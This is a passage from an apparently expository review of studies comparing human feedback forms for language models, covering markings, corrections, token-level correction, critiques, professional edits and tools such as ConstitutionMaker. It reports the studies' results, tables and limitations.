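Markings and corrections worked equally well by this measure. A fifth of the corrections took about as much annotation time as all the markings but produced a little over half the improvement. In further tests with 125 to 875 sentences, markings became more efficient from about 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) of annotation. Results from markings also varied more, so relying on a small batch of them is riskier.

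Three bilingual raters also compared a sample of the new translations with the original system's. They judged the new translation to be at least as good in 64% of cases for the system trained on markings and 65.2% for the system trained on corrections. Corrections did slightly better when only clear improvements were counted, at 49.1% against 43.0% for markings.

When the researchers replaced each annotation with a single score for the whole sentence, the results were almost the same as before, at 57.6 for markings and 57.4 for corrections. This complicates the case for markings, whose supposed advantage is that they show where the fault is. Position did matter somewhat, since random markings did worse than real ones. The measure may also be too crude to show the difference, because it penalizes good translations that are worded differently from the independent one.

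All these gains are small, and the system was a translation network much weaker than today's language models. The difference in annotation time probably applies to current models better than the tie in training results does.

### Correcting one token and letting the model continue

An annotator can also combine marking with a very small edit. *onPanda*, a tool from the Chinese AI company StepFun, shows a response as a series of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model generates one at a time. The annotator clicks on the first wrong token. The tool offers up to 20 of the model's alternatives for that position, and the annotator picks one or types something else. The tool then deletes everything after the correction, and the model generates a new continuation. The annotator repeats this until the response is acceptable.

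In the late-delivery email, the annotator might replace the opening "We" with "Hi". The model would then continue from "Hi", probably in a friendlier tone, and the annotator wouldn't have to rewrite "regret to inform you" by hand.

*onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with post-editing one response and ranking four. Three annotators worked on 21 prompts asking for image descriptions. Each annotator did seven prompts with each method and never saw the same prompt twice.

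| | Ranking four responses | Post-editing | Token correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 336 s | 681 s | 330 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 684 s | 711 s | 516 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, adapted to 0–10) | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Prompts with an acceptable response | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Preference pairs per prompt | 6.0 | 0.95 | 7.4 |
| Change in perplexity | −0.8% | +36.3% | +0.9% |

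Token correction took half as long as post-editing at the median. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to recurring errors. If a description gets an object wrong in the first sentence, a post-editor has to find and fix every later mention. With token correction, the annotator fixes the first mention and the model keeps the rest consistent with it.

The median times for ranking and token correction are nearly equal, so neither is much faster on a typical prompt. The means differ because a few difficult prompts required annotators to review four long responses. One annotator found it taxing to keep so much text in mind.

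The methods also differ in what they produce in that time. Ranking produced an acceptable response for only 11 of the 21 prompts. The other two methods produced one for every prompt by design, because annotators kept working until the response was good enough. For a developer collecting good responses for supervised fine-tuning, ranking took about 1,300 seconds per acceptable response. Ranking looks much better if the developer only wants preference pairs, because four bad responses still yield six pairs.

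Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and its minimum is 1. For the model's own responses it was 1.17, so the model gave each token a probability of about 85% on average. Post-editing raised it to 1.60, or about 63% per token, while token correction left it almost unchanged at 1.18. Post-edited responses were therefore clearly less on-policy, even though they began as the model's own drafts. In StepFun's regular annotation work, the model generated 97.0% of the tokens in accepted responses, and annotators picked 2.1% from the suggested alternatives and typed 0.9%.

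A text with low perplexity isn't necessarily good training data. If a model always makes the same mistake, the correct version must have higher perplexity than the mistake. Yang and colleagues ran no training experiment, so they didn't test whether staying this close to the model's own writing helps when training on their data.

The comparison has other weaknesses. All three annotators worked for the company that made the winning tool, although none of them had developed it. Each method also used a different program, so the form of feedback may not explain the whole difference. For example, *onPanda* colors each token by its probability, and one annotator said that this made errors faster to find. A post-editing program could color tokens too. *onPanda*'s method also depends on responses that are mostly sound. If every sentence needs correcting, the method no longer saves time or keeps the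 text close to the model's own.

An older experiment found a similar method slower than post-editing. In *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation* (Green, Wang and colleagues, 2014), professional translators either post-edited or used an interactive system that updated the rest of the translation as they typed. The interactive system took 18.7% longer from French into English (54.6 seconds per sentence against 46.0) and 22.1% longer from English into German. However, it produced better translations from French, and retraining on its output reduced later editing more than retraining on post-edits did.

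The translators in that study already knew post-editing but had never used the interactive system, and many said that they would have been as fast with it after more practice. Text length may matter too, because an early correction can prevent more later errors in a long image description than in a single sentence. Letting the model continue after a correction therefore probably saves the most time on long responses with a few errors that lead to others.

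### Quality over half an hour

Averages for a whole session hide what happens as people get tired or bored. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, asked participants to check AI-generated descriptions of short videos, up to 100 of them in 30 minutes. Half of the descriptions contained errors. Each participant used one of four methods throughout:

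- answering yes or no to whether the description was correct, which is a simple rating
- selecting the wrong words, which is marking
- selecting the wrong words and typing replacements, which is a limited edit
- writing free text, which could be a complete rewrite

The analysis covered 136 people, with 31 to 35 in each group. The yes-or-no group was the fastest, followed by the marking group. The correction and free-text groups, which had to type, were clearly slower, with no significant difference between them overall. All groups sped up, mostly after the first 25 videos, but the free-text group kept getting faster and overtook the correction group in the final quarter.

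The researchers measured quality by dividing each description into parts, such as the person, action, object and place, and counting how many each participant handled correctly. Free text scored highest for the first three quarters, then fell below both marking and correction in the last quarter. Marking and correction were steadier, perhaps because they direct attention to individual words and leave less to decide. Someone writing free text has to decide each time how much to say, and can save effort by saying less.

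The scores favor free text somewhat, because participants could raise their scores by adding correct details, which the yes-or-no and marking groups couldn't do. The decline over time is more informative than the overall lead, since each group's scoring rules stayed the same throughout. But the participants received course credit and had no use for the descriptions. A user who needs a correct text may keep up the effort for longer, or may stop giving feedback.

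Shahriari and colleagues also trained two models to judge whether a description matched its video. Free text gave the best accuracy for both models (90% and 75%), followed by corrections (84% and 68%). Marking matched a yes-or-no answer for the first model (80% for both) and did worse for the second (57% against 65%). These differences are weak evidence because the test used only ten videos. The prompts included the person's feedback, so the results also partly reflect how well a model can read feedback.

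In a further test, the researchers had a language model turn the shorter forms of feedback into full sentences before training. This raised the second model's accuracy from 68% to 82% for corrections. For yes-or-no answers, it cut accuracy from 65% to 26%, because the language model had to guess what was wrong and often made up a reason.

### Which costs recur across studies

People consistently take longer to write replacement text than to point at a fault, as both the translation students and the people checking videos did. The size of the gap depends on how much of the time they spend reading. Correcting single sentences took five times as long as marking them. In the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, which used long responses, marking passages and giving reasons added only 9% to the time for a plain choice.

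Choices also stop being quick when the texts are long. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and Weinkauf (2025) tested an interface that breaks responses into individual claims to make them easier to compare. In a study with 160 participants, it improved the accuracy of choices by 5% on average but added 18 seconds to each. In the *onPanda* study, the median time for post-editing was about twice that for ranking, but the mean was only 4% longer. Both differences are below the threefold limit from the email example, although ranking four responses is more work than a single choice between two.

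Low agreement about where the errors are also recurs across studies. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared three independent rounds of human markings on the same translations. It used the F1 score, which is 1 if two annotators mark the same errors and 0 if their markings never overlap. The score was only 0.51, even though an overlap of one character counted as a match. It was lower for minor errors (0.33) than for major ones (0.45), and annotators rarely agreed that a passage had no errors (0.10). As models improve, a larger share of the remaining errors is minor and developers need more precise markings, but the markings may become less reliable.

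Agreement was limited even on the simpler task of finding the first error. When Yang and colleagues had four people correct the same responses, any two of them chose the same token 31% of the time and came within four tokens of each other 44% of the time. Chance would have produced only 0.2% exact matches, so they were clearly responding to something in the text. When two people chose the same token, they also chose the same replacement 69% of the time. The finding that corrections are more consistent than markings comes from one study of ten people.

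Individual differences are large in all of these studies. Sarti and colleagues' model of how long translators took to edit each passage explained 93% of the variation when it included the identity of the translator and passage, but only 41% when it didn't. Studies with three or ten annotators can therefore suggest which form is faster, but the exact speed ratios could change with different people.

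Workload has the least evidence. A small user study for *TranslationCorrect* (2025), a tool for correcting translations, found lower NASA-TLX workload scores when software suggested the errors than when people annotated translations in a spreadsheet. Better software can thus make the same kind of work feel easier. The *onPanda* comparison found post-editing the most demanding method and token correction the least, but it relied on questionnaires from three people and can't rule out that differences in software explain the result.

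## Training experiments: what models learn from each form

Few researchers have trained models on different forms of feedback while keeping annotators' effort about the same. CH-Wang and colleagues came closest when they compared marking with choosing.

### A chain of small revisions

GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about each text in a set of Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, including a request for a staff training program that balances "sass" with professionalism. A Llama model with eight billion parameters then wrote two answers to each question.

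In a pilot study, three annotators explained in their own words what they liked and disliked about 100 answers. The researchers sorted these explanations into a checklist of 20 reasons to like a passage and 19 to dislike one, such as "It's too wordy." Four new annotators then highlighted passages, ticked the reasons that applied and picked the better answer. In 277 answers, they highlighted 1,303 passages they disliked and 145 they liked.

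The Llama model then revised each answer using the source text and all of the annotator's feedback. It fixed the disliked passages one at a time, in order, and wrote out the whole answer again after each fix. It could change the surrounding text if the fix required it. If the model changed several places in one step, a program rejected the chain of revisions and the model tried again.

Suppose an annotator dislikes three passages in the late-delivery email: the opening, a paragraph about the company's history and the sign-off. Fixing them one at a time gives a chain of four versions. Version 2 has a friendlier opening, version 3 also drops the paragraph, and version 4 also has a new sign-off. Preferring each version to the one before it gives three preference pairs, each differing in one place. A developer could instead use only the first pair, or a single pair that prefers version 4 to version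 1.

CH-Wang and colleagues trained copies of Llama on each kind of pair. The 95% intervals in the table show how far each model may be from the best one.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Difference from the best model | Elo, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Final versions (supervised fine-tuning only) | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
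| First revision over original | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Final version over original | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Each version over the last, sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| Each version over the last, all | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, so a gap in Elo converts to an expected win rate. The last model leads the one trained on choices by 169 points, so people should prefer its answer 73% of the time. The interval for that rate is 51% to 81%, so the advantage could be tiny. The LLM judge made 11 times as many comparisons, which gave a larger gap of 253 points, with an interval of 207 to 291.

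The chain of revisions may be unnecessary. Training on every step beat training on the final version alone by only 22 points, which is not statistically significant, and a model can write the final version in one go. A sample of 277 steps did about as well as all 1,303, so the number of pairs also mattered little. Training on first revisions did clearly worse than training on that sample by the LLM judge's scores, perhaps because first revisions fix only the first fault in an answer.

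Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of answers when they highlighted as well as chose, compared with 419 seconds when they only chose. An annotated pair of answers can yield about ten preference pairs instead of one, but CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs, because they may not all be equally useful.

The markings produced a better model than the choices did, even though annotators agreed far less on which passages to mark than on which answer to choose. The model can learn from both annotators when they mark different faults, whereas their data pulls it in opposite directions when they choose different answers.

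### Other explanations for the gap

Besides receiving different feedback, the revision models went through an extra stage of training, supervised fine-tuning on the final versions, before learning from preference pairs. The model trained on choices skipped this stage because choices don't produce revised texts. Fine-tuning alone brought no improvement (1377 against 1383), but it may have made the later training more effective.

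CH-Wang and colleagues also tried four training algorithms for each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on separate test questions. DPO worked best for choices, but it could ruin the model when trained on the stepwise revisions. Consecutive versions share almost all their text, so when DPO makes both less probable, it also makes sentences that nobody criticized less likely. An algorithm better suited to such similar texts worked best for all the revision pairs.

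Nobody checked that each version was better than the last. A half-revised answer might mix two styles and be worse than the original. The experiment was also small, with 277 annotated answers and only 40 test questions for the human judges.

The most important missing comparison is a model that revises its answers without human feedback. A model may improve an answer simply because it gets a second attempt, in which case less of the improvement comes from the annotators' feedback. Older experiments with critiques included this comparison.

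### Critiques, choices and written summaries

Researchers have revised outputs to fit critiques and then trained models on the revisions since at least 2022, when Scheurer, Campos and colleagues published *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. They wrote critiques of 100 model-written summaries of Reddit posts. A language model wrote 20 revisions of each summary, and a program selected the one most similar to the critique. After GPT-3 was trained on the selected revisions, people preferred its summaries to those by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% after training on the unrevised summaries.

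*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 5,000 posts and hired annotators. For each post, the same person chose between two summaries, critiqued a third and wrote an ideal one. The critique had to address the summary's most important shortcoming. In 77% of cases, this shortcoming was in how the summary covered the post's important information, a kind of fault that is hard to mark.

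The table shows how often people preferred each model's summaries to human ones. The standard error is about two percentage points.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the drafts | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on the unrevised drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on the annotators' own summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions based on critiques | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model picking the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

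These rates look worse than the 51% from 2022 partly because the model's summaries were compared with better ones. People preferred the hired annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' 72% of the time. But the earlier success with 100 critiques wasn't repeated. When trained on 100 critiques from hired annotators, the model did worse than the one that wrote the drafts. The researchers had often specified what the summary should include in their own critiques, while the annotators' critiques were more varied.

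GPT-3 learned slightly more from the revisions than from the annotators' summaries, although people rated the annotators' summaries higher. This is probably because the revisions were closer to on-policy data. Even before training, GPT-3 predicted them better than it predicted the annotators' summaries. But training on revisions moved the model further from its starting point, which surprised Scheurer and colleagues and doesn't fully fit this explanation.

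Choices did better than any fine-tuning method. A reward model trained on them picked the best of 64 summaries from the drafting model. The comparison was uneven, because the fine-tuned models had only one attempt per post. Combining critiques with choices worked best, which suggests that models learn different things from the two forms.

The researchers also tested how much the critiques improved the revisions. People preferred revised summaries to the drafts 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a critique, and 63.9% when it had one. Picking the best of five revisions raised the rate to 69.1%. Much of the improvement therefore came from simply revising the draft, and selection helped about as much as the critique.

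The critique made a bigger difference to how often revisions fixed the main problem. They fixed it 31% of the time without a critique and 50% with one, so even with a critique, the model often failed to do what the person asked. By comparison, the annotators' own summaries avoided the problem 74% of the time.

In 2023, only the largest models could follow critiques. When asked to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion weights succeeded 38.5% of the time, and smaller versions less than 9%. By 2025, CH-Wang and colleagues could use a model with eight billion weights to revise long answers.

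### Separate critics and editors

More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries worked on *HelpSteer3*. Three to five of them critiqued each response, and separate editors received the three critiques that agreed most about how helpful it was. The editors worked only on responses of middling quality, because *HelpSteer3* excluded those that most critics had called perfectly helpful, which need no changes, or not helpful at all, which need a complete rewrite.

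Wang and colleagues inspected cases in which the early editors had ignored the critiques, and found that the critics were right much more often than the editors. They attribute this to incentives, since an editor who notices a serious problem has to fix it, whereas a critic only has to mention it. Separating the two jobs removes this incentive from critiquing but not from editing, so the researchers had to have some of the editing redone.

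The critic and editor models trained on this data have 70 billion weights each. When a user sends a request, another model, whose weights stay fixed, drafts an answer. The critic model writes ten critiques, the system discards any that describe the draft as perfect, and the editor model revises the draft using up to three of the rest.

After supervised fine-tuning, the editor returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the critiques named clear problems. Human edits leave most of a draft unchanged, so a model that copies the draft reproduces most of its training data correctly. Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model to score good edits above both unchanged drafts and edits that ignored the critiques. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the copying. As with the partial edits in the theory section, treating edits as preferences corrected a problem caused by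 treating them as demonstrations.

The next table shows the effect of removing parts of the system. An LLM judge scored the answers to one set of easy prompts and one set of hard prompts.

| System | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Trained critic and trained editor | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| The same, without reinforcement learning | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Trained editor, no critiques | 67.4 | 84.5 |
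| Trained critic, untrained editor | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| Untrained critic and editor | 64.6 | 84.6 |

On easy prompts, the editor without critiques did best. It beat the version without reinforcement learning, the fair comparison, by three points. On hard prompts, critiques raised the score by 1.9 points, though each score has a margin of error of about 1.5. This may be because a general attempt at improvement is enough for a simple answer, while the answer to a hard coding question can contain a specific fault that someone has to point out. The untrained critic wrote critiques four to five times as long as the trained critic's, often asking for more detail, and the answers grew by more than half.

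The full system improved with more computation. With eight drafts and 16 useful critiques of each, its score on hard prompts rose to 91.0, compared with 88.5 for picking the best of 16 unedited drafts. When people compared its answers with plain drafts on 44 prompts, they preferred the system's answer 16 times and the draft 7 times, and saw no real difference 21 times.

Wang and colleagues then trained models on the finished answers, so that users wouldn't have to wait for the critiques and edits. One Llama model's score on hard prompts rose from 62.4 to 88.8. Much of this gain probably came from imitating a better model, since the model that wrote the drafts already scored 85.0 and rose only to 88.4 when trained on the same answers.

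### Edits by professional writers

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used edits to train a model to judge prose. They had 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and edited by professional writers, from the project behind *Can AI writing be salvaged?* Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. Each edited paragraph therefore gave them a preference pair and two ratings, as well as the demonstration and the cost that Misra and colleagues describe.

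They trained small reward models on 1,000 of these edits and tested how often the models picked the better of two texts. Accuracy was 67.7% after training on pairs alone, 73.4% on ratings alone, and 74.3% on both. Most of the combined result seems to come from the ratings, although there is no obvious reason why the models should learn more from them than from the pairs.

The 74.3% is an average over five collections of texts. The table compares the reward model with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and with software that detects AI-written text.

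| Texts to compare | Trained on edits | o3 | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person, one by a model | 99.8% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Long creative texts by people and models | 80.6% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Two by people | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| Two by models, judged by the public | 51.0% | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 65.0% |

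The first row inflates the average, because a judge can do well on it just by recognizing AI text. Without that row, the reward model's lead over o3 shrinks from ten points to about four. The reward model's clearest advantage is on edited AI drafts, the kind of text it was trained on.

The reward model predicted the public's choices no better than chance, and none of the systems Chakrabarty and colleagues tested exceeded 60% on the texts the public judged. Experts judged the other four collections. The public may have different preferences from professional writers, or its choices may be too inconsistent to predict, as the researchers suggest. Either way, a developer who trains on experts' edits shouldn't expect the model to win more public votes.

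The reward model's scores also reflected partial improvements. Writers made about eight edits per paragraph, and the researchers applied these one at a time. The median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, although the model had been trained only on paragraphs with all the edits or none.

Critiques helped a larger model learn from the edits. A Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 57.6% accuracy when it trained on pairs alone, and 70.2% when each pair came with an explanation of which paragraph was better and why. A language model wrote these explanations, using five examples from two professional writers, and the Llama model didn't see any during the test. An explanation may help because an edited paragraph differs from its draft in many places, and the pair alone doesn't show which differences matter.

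Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained language models to edit as the writers had, by finding a weak phrase, proposing a replacement and inserting it. They generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts and discarded any that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked three versions of each draft from 1 (best) to 3. The original drafts had an average rank of 2.26, randomly selected edited versions 2.09, and the versions the reward model scored highest 1.58. As in the summarization experiment, much of the improvement came from selecting a good revision. Models seem to have learned more from the edits about judging prose than about writing it.

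### The wording of a critique

Two critiques can make the same point and still lead to different revisions. In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate sentences from the British and German parliaments and critique the translations. Another model rewrote 29,400 of the critiques in several styles, with instructions to keep the score, the main issue and the recommendation the same. The model that had produced each translation then revised it.

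In one example, the German text says heart disease kills more people than all other causes combined, but the translation reads "more than any other single factor". The detailed critique also explains what the translator got right and why another phrase sounds awkward. The short critique contains the score, the two inaccurate phrases and a request to revise them.

| Critique | Average translation quality |
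|---|---|
| None (original translations) | 83.46 |
| Original wording | 82.13 |
| Short | 83.30 |
| Detailed | 80.67 |
| Neutral tone | 83.50 |
| Positive tone | 81.78 |
| Negative tone | 81.69 |
| Labeled fields | 83.69 |
| A single paragraph | 83.43 |

The first two rows cover all the translations and the others a subset, so small differences between the two groups mean little. The comparison between short and detailed critiques is much more reliable, because short critiques did better in all 42 combinations of translator and language pair. A second automatic measure, applied to a sample, also showed this advantage but showed no benefit from labeled fields.

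Revising from the original critiques made the translations worse on average, though short critiques mostly avoided this. In a smaller test, asking for a second version without a critique raised quality by 0.39 points. Critiques helped most where the drafts were weak. They raised quality by 3.29 points for German into Chinese, where the drafts averaged 71, and lowered it by 5.01 points for English into Spanish, where the drafts averaged 88.

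The results for tone are less reliable. Liu and colleagues used language models to check a sample of the rewritten critiques, and only 7 of the 12 negative ones fully preserved the original judgment. In some, a minor reservation had become a harsh verdict, so the translators were responding to changes in content as well as tone.

The study doesn't show why detail hurt. Detail may distract the translator, or short critiques may resemble the instructions models train on. No person wrote a critique or judged a translation, and the critics were fairly small models whose complaints may have been wrong. A detailed critique from someone who knows both languages might help.

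An experiment with computer code found the opposite pattern. Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Talk*, gave ten models a one-sentence summary of a programming problem. A language model playing the user had the full problem and a correct solution, and gave feedback for up to five rounds. On one set of problems, the models' programs passed 3% of tests without user feedback, 27% with one-sentence critiques, 38% with paragraphs and 43% with suggested code. On all three sets of problems, either paragraphs or suggested code helped most.

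The two findings are compatible if the critic's knowledge matters more than the critique's length. The simulated user had information that the models lacked, so a longer critique could convey more of it. In the translation study, the extra words mostly justified a judgment already in the short version. For the late-delivery email, mentioning that this client has already complained twice would probably help, but a paragraph on why long emails are annoying would not.

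Pan and colleagues found that with suggested code, which is close to an edit, stronger models were more likely to make a program worse when the simulated user correctly said whether it worked than when the user got this wrong. This didn't happen with feedback written as sentences or paragraphs. In the same study, paragraphs also led to more superficial changes than suggested code did.

People's written critiques may also leave out difficulties that their behavior reveals. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) compares four sources of critiques for improving the code of websites. Written human feedback yielded the fewest critiques and generally the smallest revisions. Critiques inferred from how people used the sites were also few, at three to four per site. But with one model they led to 365 added lines of code, compared with 188 for written feedback, though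 a larger revision isn't necessarily a better one.

### Human effort in these comparisons

CH-Wang and colleagues' comparison of markings and choices is the only one here that keeps annotators' time nearly equal. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues used the same number of posts for each form, but the forms took very different amounts of time. They measured these times on a smaller set of posts, leaving out very short and very long times. The totals below assume that the averages from that set hold for all 5,000 posts.

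| Form | Average time per post | Time for 5,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 61.5 s | 85 hours |
| Critique | 182.5 s | 253 hours |
| Ideal summary | 195.5 s | 272 hours |

Comparing equal numbers of each form therefore favors critiques and ideal summaries over choices. In the 85 hours that 5,000 choices took, the annotators could have written only about 1,700 critiques. Choices still produced better summaries than critiques did, and their lead would probably be larger if annotators spent equal time on each, although the 64 attempts per post required extra computation. The comparison between critiques and ideal summaries is fairer because they took similar amounts of time. The best method needed both choices and critiques, which together took about 339 hours.

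The *HelpSteer3* experiments don't compare forms of feedback at equal effort. The editor that worked without critiques was still trained on edits that people had based on critiques, so its good results on easy prompts don't show that developers could have done without the critics. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the same writers' choices or critiques, so their results don't show whether editing was the best use of the writers' time. Only the website experiment among those on wording used human feedback, and it compares the number of critiques and the size of revisions rather than the time people spent.

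Collecting critiques for only a small part of the data can limit the cost. The reward model in *EnGRICH* (2026) writes a critique of two responses before predicting which one people prefer. It learns from a few choices with human critiques and many without. Training uses the human critiques to identify which points a good critique should cover, then applies those criteria to the rest of the data. Users' follow-up messages and clinicians' edits cost even less, because people produce them while doing their own work.

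## A user study of turning reactions into lasting rules

Turning a reaction into a rule for the prompt avoids training the model, but it is difficult because people react to one answer, while a rule has to cover answers nobody has seen yet. In *ConstitutionMaker*, Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) studied how people turn reactions into rules and built a tool to help them.

### Two hard steps

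The researchers began by watching eight professionals, two designers and six software engineers, write rules for chatbots of their choice. The participants said it was hard to put a reaction into words, and then to turn those words into an instruction for the model. For example, someone might know that they disliked a chatbot for not introducing itself, but not how to phrase the rule. Many replies were also passable, which made it hard to imagine better ones. Rules generally worked better when they specified what should happen and when.

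Some participants in *Botender* (2025), a study of communities designing chatbots together, wanted similar help. They expected a thumbs up or down to improve the chatbot directly, but had to revise the prompt themselves.

Petridis and colleagues collected 79 rules from this early work. Some applied to every reply, such as "Act grumpy all the time", and others only under a condition, such as waiting to write an itinerary until the user has provided all the necessary information. A single reaction rarely shows when the rule should apply. Someone who writes "too long" about the late-delivery email may want every email to be shorter, only emails to clients, or only this one.

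The finished tool shows three candidate replies at each turn of a conversation. The user can praise, critique or rewrite any of them. For praise and critiques, a language model suggests three reasons why the reply is good or bad, and the user picks one or writes their own. The model then turns the reason into a rule, using the conversation to determine when the rule should apply. After a rewrite, the model describes how the two versions differ and derives a rule from the difference. The rule goes into the chatbot's prompt. The user can edit it there and rewind the conversation to test it.

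One participant asked a food chatbot which pizzeria on a list had the best thin crust, and it named one. He disliked the reply but couldn't say why. He then picked one of the suggested reasons, that the reply left out the other pizzerias. The model turned this into a rule that if a user asks about an attribute of items in a list, the chatbot should cover every item that has it. The chatbot's new replies compared the crusts at each pizzeria. The rule also applies to lists of hotels or phones, which he hadn't mentioned.

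The model can add a lot even when people write their own critique. Another participant told a vacation chatbot about a week-long trip to Japan and immediately got a seven-day itinerary. She wrote that the reply ignored the user's interests. The model turned her critique into a rule that when the user mentions a location, the chatbot should ask about their interests before providing an itinerary. She hadn't specified when the rule should apply or what the chatbot should do, but she felt that the rule matched what she had in mind.

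### The test with 14 participants

Petridis and colleagues then tested ConstitutionMaker with 14 professionals at a large technology company. Each participant wrote rules for a vacation chatbot and a meal-planning chatbot for 20 minutes each, using ConstitutionMaker for one and a simpler version for the other. The simpler version showed one reply at a time, and participants had to write every rule themselves.

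| | ConstitutionMaker | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Rules per chatbot | 6.78 | 4.42 |
| Had to work very hard mentally | 3.0 | 5.21 |
| Could write rules quickly and efficiently | 5.86 | 3.64 |
| Found it easy to turn feedback into rules | 5.86 | 3.93 |
| Could write rules that guide the chatbot effectively | 5.79 | 4.0 |

The last four rows show average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7. All the differences in the table are statistically significant, and 12 of the 14 participants preferred ConstitutionMaker.

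These are large differences in how the work felt, but nobody independently judged whether the chatbots improved. The number of rules doesn't measure quality either. The researchers encouraged participants to write at least ten rules per chatbot, which favors a tool that can produce a rule in a few clicks.

The two versions also led people to write different kinds of rules. With the simpler version, they mostly wrote rules when the chatbot did something wrong. With ConstitutionMaker, they usually looked for the best of the three replies and praised a quality that their rules didn't yet cover. If they disliked all three, they critiqued them instead. Many of the extra rules therefore required something the chatbot already did sometimes.

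Such rules can still be useful, because a chatbot may not do the same thing next time. One participant was planning a trip with two young children and asked for hikes. Only one of the three replies mentioned that its hikes suited young children. She praised that reply, which led to a rule about considering what the user said earlier. When she later used the simpler version, she said she sometimes didn't know what she was missing.

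Her account suggests that alternatives help people notice what they want. The experiment can't show how much they help, because the simpler version lacked both the alternatives and the tools for wording a rule. A version with three replies but no suggested reasons would have separated the two effects.

### Whose reasons are they?

| Starting point | Rules | Reason suggested by the model | Participant's own words |
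|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| Critique | 28 | 8 | 20 |
| Rewrite | 13 | – | 13 |
| Rule written by hand | 14 | – | 14 |

Participants wrote most of their complaints themselves but almost none of their praise. The model supplied the reason for 45 of the 95 rules and wrote the first draft of 81. Participants found rewriting a bit cumbersome and preferred to describe what they liked or disliked. This is consistent with annotation experiments in which editing took longer.

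The man who asked about pizza said the suggestions gave him "at least one of many potential reasons" for his dislike. He may have recognized his own reason or adopted a plausible one. When a user adopts a suggested reason, the tool makes a rule out of a feature the user may not care about. This seems especially likely with praise, since almost any accurate description of a good reply sounds like a reason to like it. Petridis and colleagues didn't ask people for their reasons before showing the suggestions, so nobody knows how often people adopted a reason they didn't already have.

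Later studies make the concern more plausible. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by a language model can change how plausible people find an answer. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students received eight AI suggestions for revising a text, some of them flawed. Having to justify their decisions in writing cut their odds of accepting a flawed suggestion by about 73%, while they still accepted the sound ones. A tool like ConstitutionMaker could ask for the user's own reason before suggesting any, but users would then lose some of the effort it saves them.

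People's explanations of their own preferences can also be wrong. According to *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people overstate how much urgency makes them want help with an email and understate how much the effort of writing it matters. This may be because urgency sounds more professional.

A stated reason is better than a guess based on a choice alone. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies politely ask what this means. The annotator chose the longer one because the other seemed "a little snarky" in asking the user to rephrase in English. From the choice alone, a model might infer that people want more detail. Bell and colleagues used such reasons to write a set of rules, which 41 of 51 people preferred to rules inferred from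 choices alone. But half of their rules came from a survey of people's values, so the result doesn't show how much the annotators' reasons helped.

### Whether the model follows the rules

Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, measured whether the model does what its user wants, which the ConstitutionMaker study did not. Sixteen students wrote instructions for a model that moderates online comments. When a student marked one of the model's decisions as wrong, a tool suggested two reasons, and the student could pick one or write another. The tool then generated three similar comments to test the reason and proposed a change to the instructions.

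Afterwards, the students labeled 20 new comments themselves. The model's decisions matched these labels better when the students had used the full tool (an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match) than when they had used a basic editor (0.56). Students also felt that the full tool reflected their adjustments better. These results support Petridis and colleagues' finding that help with wording makes people feel more able to steer a model, and add evidence that it also improves their ability to do so.

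The study doesn't show which feature helped, because the basic editor again lacked several at once. It also doesn't resolve the worry that users may adopt suggested reasons instead of giving their own. If a suggestion changes a student's mind, it changes both the instructions and the labels, so the score can rise even when the reason came from the suggestion. One student found the suggestions helpful because reasons can be hard to put into words, but worried that some users would stop thinking for themselves.

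A clear rule may also have little effect on the model. *TellOnce* tested six models on preferences taken from one programmer's past corrections. The models complied in 31.6% of cases without rules and in 55.0% when the prompt included the rules as plain text. Compliance reached 70.1% when each rule came with explicit conditions and the system checked the model's work against it. ConstitutionMaker adds its rules as plain text, so better wording probably solves only part of the problem.

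### Rules inferred from edits

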